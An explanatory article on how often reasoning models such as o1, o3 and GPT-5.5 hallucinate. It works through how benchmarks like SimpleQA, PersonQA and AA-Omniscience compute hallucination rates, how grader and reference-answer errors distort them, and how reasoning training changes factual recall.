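# Hallucination rates of reasoning models and the effect of web search

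## What reasoning models, hallucination and search grounding are

In April 2025, OpenAI published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a report on the safety tests of two new models. In these tests, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on a set of questions about people. OpenAI did not know why and wrote that the cause needed more research.

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A hallucination is a claim that the model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it cites or was given. Reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Many chat products also give the model a web search tool. Search grounding means basing an answer on pages that the model retrieves while answering,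 and o3 can retrieve pages in the middle of its chain of thought.

### Recalling a fact from memory

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. What the model learns about the world is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Without a search tool or a supplied document, the model has no other source of facts.

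Researchers partly understand how a model retrieves a stored fact. The model passes the words of a prompt through a stack of layers, each with two main components. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each word separately, and attention moves information between words. *Attention Satisfies* (2023) uses the example prompt "LeBron James professionally plays". The MLP layers supply the information about basketball at the words "LeBron James", and attention then carries it to the last word of the prompt, where the model produces "basketball". According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), the early and middle layers build up many attributes of the subject at once, and attention then extracts the one needed to complete the prompt. Some of these measurements come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so they are a better guide to the general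 mechanism than to its details in current models.

A language model generates a next word whether or not its parameters contain the relevant fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

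Models make the most errors on rare facts of this sort. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a quiz dataset. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents increased from ten to ten thousand. People who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model on the full text, then retrained it without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, which points to a causal link.

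Kalai and colleagues add a mathematical reason to expect false statements, even from training text without a single mistake in it. They compare two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting given statements into valid ones and errors. Any pretrained model can do the sorting after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also produce errors, at a rate with a lower bound:

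error rate in producing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The sorting test is half valid statements and half errors. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. The ratio of right to wrong answers is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model has no information about a group of birthdays, it sorts half of them wrong, and the bound is close to 100%. As a rule of thumb for real training text, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the pretrained model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This rule concerns models before any further training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for errors about facts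 that appear more than once, such as references to well-known books.

The idea that models store rare facts poorly needs qualifying for newer models, which can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It tested storage by giving each model the article's text up to the answer and checking whether the model could supply the rest. It tested recall with plain questions in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without a chain of thought.

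Rarity reduced recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% and 84.6% respectively. The recall test was strict, because a model had to pass four questions about a fact to count as knowing it. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, and more obscure ones, such as the history of a small local museum, may well be missing from the parameters altogether.

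### What reinforcement learning adds

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer, such as calculation steps, false starts and corrections. Ordinary language models will write a short one if the user asks, while reasoning models write a long one without being asked because their training rewarded the answers it led to.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the training makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. OpenAI describes the training of o3 only in general terms, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a pretrained model and set it problems with checkable answers. For mathematics, a rule compared the final result with the known solution; for programming, software ran the model's code against a set of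 tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training compared them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) ÷ (standard deviation of all r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and Aᵢ is its "advantage". A positive advantage makes the text of that attempt more probable in future, and a negative one less probable. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

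An outcome reward is a training reward that depends only on whether the final answer counts as correct. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers also use the term "verifiable rewards" when a fixed rule does the checking. For R1-Zero, the first version of R1, DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers, but did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, and it began to go back over its own steps without being taught to. R1-Zero was weaker at writing and open-domain question answering, so DeepSeek put the final R1 through further stages of training, in which separate scoring models judged the answers to general requests.

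A chain of thought can also help models recall plain facts. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models trained for reasoning used one to recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and a much smaller share of those they had not stored. From this, one might have expected o3 to do better than o1 on every measure.

A model can also decline to answer or say that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. A model that describes the shop's unique collection of novels has hallucinated. Abstaining avoids this, though it adds nothing to what the model knows. A simple outcome reward scores both abstention and a wrong guess as zero, which is one suspected reason for results like o3's.

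### Contradicting the world and departing from a document

There are two kinds of hallucination, depending on what the output is checked against. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls a statement a factuality hallucination if it contradicts real-world facts or has no support in them. Crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone is one example. The second kind, faithfulness hallucinations, includes departures from a text the model was given. In the survey's example, a document says the source of the Nile is in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. A summary that adds a claim missing from the document is also a faithfulness hallucination, even if the claim contradicts nothing in the document.

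A true answer can still be a hallucination. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that says Cape Town hosted the latest Summer Olympics. A user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Paris did host the Games, but the answer is a hallucination because the user asked what the document says.

A model can be good at avoiding one kind of hallucination and poor at avoiding the other. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested both in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on long answers that had to stick to a supplied document and 30.7% on short questions answered from memory. o3 did better from memory, scoring 57.1%, compared with 36.2% on the documents.

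Researchers define hallucination in different ways. Older research dealt mostly with systems that summarised or translated a given text, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness to that text. Bang and colleagues want to limit the term to output that conflicts with the training data or the input. By their definition, a model whose training data end in 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games host, although the answer is out of date. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes the same approach. A broader definition counts any false statement that a model presents as fact, including the Tokyo answer. This definition fits web search better, since users search largely to get past the limits of the training data.

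### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks in which year the maritime museum of Port Ellery, an invented town, moved into its present building. The museum opened in 1971 and moved in 1994. An answer with search goes through these stages:

1. The model either calls the search tool or answers at once. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model makes this choice itself by default, and typically searches when a question concerns events after its training data end. It can go wrong by skipping the search and giving a year from memory.
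2. It writes a query. If it leaves out the word "maritime", the results may be about the town's art museum.
3. The search engine returns a ranked list of results. A travel blog with the wrong year may stand at the top, and the museum's own site may be missing.
4. The model opens one or more of the pages. It may pick the blog and pass over a local newspaper's report of the move.
5. It reads what it has opened. On a page that gives both years, it can take 1971 for the year of the move.
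6. It writes the answer, and may add a detail that no page contains, such as the name of an architect.
7. It attaches citations, usually links beside the sentences they are meant to support. A link may lead to a page that never mentions the move, or to no page at all.

The model can repeat the first five stages several times. The 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested averaged three to five searches per question. After each search, the software added the results to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words.

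Opening a page is a separate step from searching, and the model skips it for some answers. A search tool may return only snippets, the short extracts that appear under each title in a list of results. OpenAI's web search documentation lists searching, opening a page and searching within a page as three different actions, with the last two supported in reasoning models. Microsoft's documentation for its version of the tool marks opening pages as "Deep Research only", a mode meant for long investigations. An ordinary answer can therefore cite a page even though the model has received only two lines of it. If the snippet reads "the museum, founded in 1971, has a new home", the model does not have the year of the move, which is elsewhere on the page.

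Search also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the retrieved text and the model's memory both influence each word of the answer. A model may take the year from the newspaper and the architect from memory, then put both in one sentence with one link at the end. A correct answer with a link beside it is therefore weak evidence that the model got the answer from that page. When Cheng and colleagues built their search test, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer correctly without searching, but they concede that nobody can guarantee that an answer is absent from every model's training data.

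## How a hallucination rate is counted: the o3 results worked through

The finding about o3 comes from a table in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI tested o1, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model released alongside o3, on two sets of questions with short answers. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. SimpleQA has about four thousand questions on many topics; one asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. For each set, OpenAI reported an accuracy, meaning how often the model answered correctly, and a "hallucination rate".

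| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | accuracy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| PersonQA | hallucination rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA | accuracy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA | hallucination rate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The difference between o1 and o3 was harder to explain, since o3 had both higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate on each test. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. The card originally contained only the PersonQA figures. OpenAI later added the SimpleQA figures and noted that the effect looked minor on that test.

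### What the published figures measure

OpenAI did not define the hallucination rate any further, and it loosely describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers. If accuracy and the hallucination rate were both shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 1, since every attempt is either right or wrong. For o1 on PersonQA they add up to 0.63, so both are probably shares of all the questions, with o1 abstaining on the remaining 37%.

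The table would also fit if accuracy were a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempts only, but OpenAI's later publications make this less likely. In a web article on their paper, Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model, answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the other 52%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same model a hallucination rate of 0.26 on this test. As a share of attempts, the rate would have been 0.54. OpenAI probably counted PersonQA in the same way, but this is an inference from the SimpleQA figures.

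### Three ratios from the same answers

On this reading, o1 answered 47 of every 100 PersonQA questions correctly and 16 wrongly, and abstained on 37. o3 answered 59 correctly and 33 wrongly, and abstained on 8. It therefore attempted 29 more questions than o1 (92 against 63), and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. These are differences between totals, and OpenAI has not published the results question by question, so o3 may have corrected some of o1's mistakes and made new ones on questions that o1 got right.

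There are at least three ways to turn such counts into a rate:

wrong-answer share = wrong ÷ all questions

error rate among attempts = wrong ÷ (right + wrong)

wrong share of non-correct responses = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

Applied to OpenAI's figures, they give the following percentages:

| Test | Ratio | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | wrong-answer share | 16 | 33 | 48 |
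| PersonQA | error rate among attempts | 25 | 36 | 57 |
| PersonQA | wrong share of non-correct responses | 30 | 80 | 75 |
| SimpleQA | wrong-answer share | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| SimpleQA | error rate among attempts | 48 | 51 | 80 |
| SimpleQA | wrong share of non-correct responses | 83 | 100 | 99 |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 if the rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. If only attempted questions count, o3's error rate was 1.4 times o1's. Among responses that were not correct, the share that were wrong answers rather than abstentions was 2.7 times as high for o3 as for o1. By this last measure o4-mini did better than o3, although it gave 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini abstained on 16 of the 64 it didn't get right, while o3 abstained on 8 of 41.

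The wrong-answer share measures how many false answers a user will receive for a given number of questions, and a model can reduce it to zero by never answering. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the error rate among attempts. The wrong share of non-correct responses measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right one. This measure is easy to misread for very accurate models because it excludes right answers. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones scores 100%, while a model with 10 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 abstentions scores 50%.

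On SimpleQA, o1 and o3 had similar error rates on the questions they attempted. o3 had a larger share of wrong answers overall mostly because it attempted practically every question, while o1 abstained on 9 in 100. On PersonQA, the gap in error rates on attempted questions is wider, but it does not show that o3 has weaker factual recall than o1. If a model starts attempting questions it would previously have skipped, most of them will be hard, so its error rate will rise even if all its earlier answers stay the same.

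Whether o3's additional answers were worth having depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, describes a score that gives one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus p points for a wrong answer. Per 100 PersonQA questions, o1 scores 47 − 16p and o3 scores 59 − 33p. The two scores are equal when p is 12/17, or about 0.71, and o1 scores higher when p is above that. When p is 1, o1 scores 31 points and o3 scores 26.

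Wei and colleagues' main summary figure, the F-score, puts o3 ahead of o1 instead, by 0.61 to 0.58. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that are correct. They concede that it can reward guessing, because a guess with at least a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected score. Algebraically, the threshold is even lower, at half the current F-score. For o1 that is 29%, and o3's net additional answers were right 41% of the time, enough to raise the score.

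### The 86% hallucination rate of GPT-5.5

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the wrong share of non-correct responses in its AA-Omniscience benchmark and calls it simply the hallucination rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions from law, health, software engineering and other professional fields. The models answer from memory, with an instruction to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question whose answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, the formulas are:

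accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026) gives GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer fully correctly. Those made up 43% of the questions, and 86% of 43% is about 37%, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. It gave partial answers or abstained on the other 6%. Subtracting the wrong answers from the correct ones gives an index of 57 − 37 = 20, the same score as on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*.

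Working backwards through the same formulas gives the counts for GPT-5.5's rivals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and an index of 26, so it answered about 46% of the questions correctly and 20% incorrectly. GPT-5.5's published rate was 2.4 times that of Opus 4.7, but it gave only 1.9 times as many wrong answers. Leaving partial answers aside, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 39% of the questions it attempted and Opus 4.7 on 30%, a ratio of 1.3.

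A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. In the benchmark's first results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These figures mean that Haiku answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, Haiku got 58% wrong and GPT-5 got 56% wrong. Haiku had the advantage of abstaining far more often, which is useful if the user or the software can then look up the answer elsewhere.

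The index has its own weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Since GPT-5.5's release, Artificial Analysis has also removed questions that had become too easy (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). This lowered most models' scores, so the April figures are not comparable with later ones.

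### Counting claims in long answers

A biography or a travel plan contains many claims, and a single grade for the whole text would not show how many of them are false or unsupported. Researchers therefore often compute a claim-level rate. They extract the factual claims from the answer, check each one, and divide the number of false or unsupported claims by the number checked.

OpenAI published its instructions for this procedure in the GPT-5 card. o3 first reads the answer and lists every relevant claim as a sentence that makes sense on its own. In OpenAI's example, two sentences about Barack Obama yield six claims, including "Barack Obama is an attorney" and "Barack Obama served as president from 2009 to 2017". Another copy of o3 with a browsing tool then checks the claims in groups of ten. It may run up to three searches per claim and marks each one as true, false or unsure.

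The result depends heavily on what the questions ask for. Without search, o3 had a claim-level rate of 7.9% on LongFact-Objects, which asks for detailed answers about specific things such as people or places, and 24.2% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. Both figures come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart in the same card. On SimpleQA, also without search, o3's wrong-answer share was 46%, according to the card. These numbers do not contradict one another, because the model can leave out a date it does not know when writing a biography, whereas a SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact.

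The length of an answer affects the count in several ways. Suppose each claim has a probability r of being false, independently of the others. An answer with n claims then contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 5%, the chance of at least one error is 40% for an answer with 10 claims and 92% for one with 50. A long report can therefore have a low claim-level rate and still almost certainly contain an error.

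Real errors are not independent. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models for the same facts separately and as part of longer queries. Models sometimes gave a fact correctly when asked for it alone but got it wrong in the longer answer. Accuracy was also lower for facts that came later in the answer, so the claim-level rate can rise with length. Correct and incorrect claims also tended to come in runs, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers than the formula predicts.

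Whether you count claims or responses can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares the company's models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with search available. Of o3's claims, 12.7% were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, an older model that does not write a long chain of thought. But 22.0% of o3's responses had at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Length is one likely reason, because o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per response and GPT-4o averaged 6.8. Both differences are too small to be strong evidence that either model is more accurate.

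A claim-level rate can also fall without any errors being removed. An answer with 2 false claims out of 10 has a rate of 20%. Adding ten safe, obvious claims lowers the rate to 10%, but both false claims remain. OpenAI's count of correct claims per response helps to rule out this kind of padding. gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, had 4.5% incorrect claims and made 7.2 correct claims per response, slightly fewer than o3, so padding does not explain its lower rate.

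### Errors made by the grader

All these numbers depend on an automatic grader, and grading is much easier with a reference answer. SimpleQA's grader has one to compare with each response. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves, they disagreed with only two of the grades. A claim from a long answer has no reference answer, so the grader has to find evidence and interpret it.

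For the tests on typical ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI had people check claims independently, and their judgments matched the automatic grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which it took as a reason to trust the grader. But disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with error rates of 5% to 13%. Two raters who each marked 12.7% of claims as false at random would agree on about 78% of all claims. The 75% would be more reassuring if the sample contained an unusually large share of doubtful claims, but OpenAI does not explain how it chose the sample.

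A small share of false alarms can distort a low hallucination rate. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are false, and that the grader catches four-fifths of these but also flags 5% of the true claims. The measured rate is then 4% + 4.75% = 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged claims are true. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, provided the grader makes the same mistakes about each model. This condition may not hold in OpenAI's tests on LongFact and FActScore, where o3 was both the grader and one of the models tested.

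### Why figures for the same model differ

In its April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 0.49 and a hallucination rate of 0.51 for o3 on SimpleQA. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, the figures were 0.54 and 0.46. For o4-mini, accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.24 and the hallucination rate fell from 0.79 to 0.75. OpenAI notes in both cards that it tests the latest versions of models already in use, so the values may differ from those at launch. With more than four thousand questions, random variation between runs should be well under five points, which suggests that the model, its settings or the grading had changed. This five-point change in o3's results is almost as large as the seven-point gap between o1 and o3 in the April card, so the SimpleQA gap is weak evidence about how the two models differ.

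SimpleQA is also hard by design, so its rates do not apply to everyday questions. Human trainers wrote each question with a single answer and a link to a page that supported it. They could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered it wrong. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed, which left 4,326 questions. Anthropic's Claude models also scored low, so the test is not hard only for OpenAI's models, even though their errors were used to select the questions.

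Some of the reference answers are wrong or disputable. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as not matching the reference answers. The grader was mistaken in 15 of these cases, and in 13 the trainer had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions or reference answers, so they estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. For example, one question asked what year a Canadian exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015.

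Google researchers found further problems with the test and built a smaller version, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, nearly 3% of the original set. They removed questions that shared a source page or resembled one another, rebalanced the topics, and checked the reference answers against several sources. At that last step they dropped 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions because they were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This is a much larger share than 3%, probably in part because they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. A correct answer is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong, so selecting hard questions also selects faulty ones.

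The final set has 1,000 questions and more lenient rules for grading numerical answers. Under the old rules, a model that gave 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was marked wrong because the reference answer is 2,111,578. The new version accepts a range around the reference answer. This change raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions.

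The SimpleQA Verified results also show that two models can have similar error rates on the questions they attempt but very different overall results, because one abstains more often. o3 attempted 99.3% of the questions and got 48% of those wrong, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and got 46% of those wrong. o3 therefore answered about 48% of all questions wrong, and Opus 4 about 16%. But o3 also answered 51.6% of all questions correctly, compared with 19.2% for Opus 4.

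Outside researchers cannot examine PersonQA in the same way. OpenAI has not released the questions, and in the o3 card it does not state how many there are or how it chose and checked them. If PersonQA has faulty reference answers, they would raise the wrong-answer share more for a model that attempts nearly every question than for one that often abstains. They could therefore account for part of the 17-point gap between o1 and o3, but almost certainly not most of it. At SimpleQA's estimated fault rate of 3%, o3's 29 additional attempts per 100 questions would include only about one faulty question.

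## Whether reasoning models hallucinate more than other models

o3 gave more wrong answers than o1, but both are reasoning models, so comparing them cannot settle whether reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. To find out what training for reasoning changes, researchers have to compare a reasoning model with the non-reasoning model its developers started from. On questions answered without search, some reasoning models recall facts slightly better than the models they came from, and others do much worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each made fewer factual errors than an earlier model, so the rise from o1 to o3 does not seem to have been the start of a trend.

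### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model in different ways. Many begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate long example chains of thought, and then apply reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some use only reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Others use only supervised fine-tuning, on chains of thought that a stronger reasoning model has written, a method called distillation.

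Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared twelve reasoning models made in these ways with non-reasoning counterparts. They used all of SimpleQA and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an older and much easier quiz dataset. They left out the Wikipedia excerpts that come with TriviaQA so that the models had to answer from memory. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the study, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. A plain text comparison would have been too strict. For example, it would have marked "Brunei" wrong where the reference answer was "Abode of Peace", another name for the country.

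The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with the non-reasoning model's score first.

| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
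| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → DeepSeek distillation | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DeepSeek distillation | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
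| | LLaMA-3.1-8B → DeepSeek distillation | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | LLaMA-3.3-70B → DeepSeek distillation | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that had both kinds of training gained accuracy on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Each of the eight that had only one kind lost accuracy on average across the two tests, although a few improved slightly on one of them. The four models' gains were small. GLM-4-Z1-32B's 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA could be due to chance, but the TriviaQA gains of 2.2 to 4.0 points are too large for that, given the number of questions.

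These results do not prove that combining the two methods protects a model's factual accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested models that others had released, so they acknowledge that they could not control the training data, the number of training steps or other settings. Most of the models with both kinds of training are also companies' main products. DeepSeek, for instance, gave R1 further training on general requests, while the developers of DeepMath-Zero trained it on a set of mathematics problems. The broader training may have helped R1 as much as the order of the stages did.

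Some of the comparisons also replace the model that the reasoning model was trained from with a related one. DeepSeek built R1 from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, but running the base model was too expensive, so Yao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which had already been trained as a chat assistant. Part of R1's 4.7-point gain on SimpleQA may therefore come from differences between the two assistants that are unrelated to reasoning.

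Model size also appears to matter. The distilled 8-billion-parameter LLaMA lost an average of 9.6 points across the two tests, while the 70-billion-parameter one lost 2.0. The smaller of the DeepSeek distillations of Qwen2.5 also lost more. Among the models trained only with reinforcement learning, the two with 7 billion parameters lost 20 and 30 points on TriviaQA, while the one with 32 billion lost fewer than 6. The models with both kinds of training show no such pattern, since the 9-billion-parameter GLM model gained about as much as the 32-billion-parameter one.

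### Switching thinking on and off in one model

Qwen3-32B provides the cleanest comparison in the study because it can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same parameters, so differences in training data cannot explain the result. With a chain of thought, it correctly answered 4 more of every 100 TriviaQA questions and about 1 more of every 100 SimpleQA questions.

Yao and colleagues suggest that a model combines facts better when it writes out what it knows. This agrees with the later finding by Calderon and colleagues that a chain of thought helps models recall stored facts. It may also explain why thinking helped less on SimpleQA, since a small model can't recall an obscure fact it never stored.

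However, this kind of test measures only the effect of the chain of thought when the model answers. Qwen3-32B was trained for reasoning, whether thinking is on or off. If that training had made it worse at recalling facts, both scores would be lower and the difference between them could stay the same. Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was trained from captures this loss, but it mixes the effects of the training with those of the chain of thought.

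### Loops and mismatched answers

To see how the errors arose, Yao and colleagues collected wrong answers from three of the reasoning models and had Qwen3-32B check them for two faults. In the first, which they call flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording one mistaken idea and never tries another. For example, when asked what Daemon Targaryen, a character in *House of the Dragon*, told Rhaenyra about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating the same false quotation and never gave an answer.

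The other fault is a think-answer mismatch, where the final answer differs from the conclusion of the chain of thought. When asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model chose Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought, with a note that it was not entirely confident. Its final answer was Fred Hager, with no caveat. The reference answer was Keppard, which may also be wrong, since the band is generally credited to Jelly Roll Morton.

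The percentages below are shares of each model's wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | both | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Distilled Qwen | fine-tuning only | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Neither fault appeared in the non-reasoning Qwen models, so reasoning creates new ways to fail. But these faults explain only part of the lost accuracy. At most 19% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA had either fault, or about 12 of every 100 questions, while its accuracy fell by 20 points. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all 12 correctly, about 8 points of the drop remain unexplained.

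An endless loop is also not a hallucination in the sense used here, because the user receives no answer and therefore no false statement. The loop still counts as a wrong answer in the accuracy score, so some of the decline measured for models like DeepMath-Zero comes from responses they never finished.

### Confidence and accuracy

A wrong answer is less of a problem if there is some sign that it is unreliable. One possible sign is inconsistency, because a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Yao and colleagues asked several models each TriviaQA question ten times and took the most common answer, a. They defined the model's confidence in it as:

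P(a) = number of attempts that gave a ÷ 10

In a well-calibrated model, answers that appear in seven of the ten attempts are right about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of questions with similar confidence, so a value of 0 would be perfect.

This error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.112 to 0.127 for the distilled Qwen2.5-14B, and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. The Qwen3-14B result is the most informative because agreement among the model's answers had become a less reliable sign that they were right, even though its accuracy on TriviaQA had risen slightly. DeepMath-Zero had become much less accurate, which can raise the error on its own.

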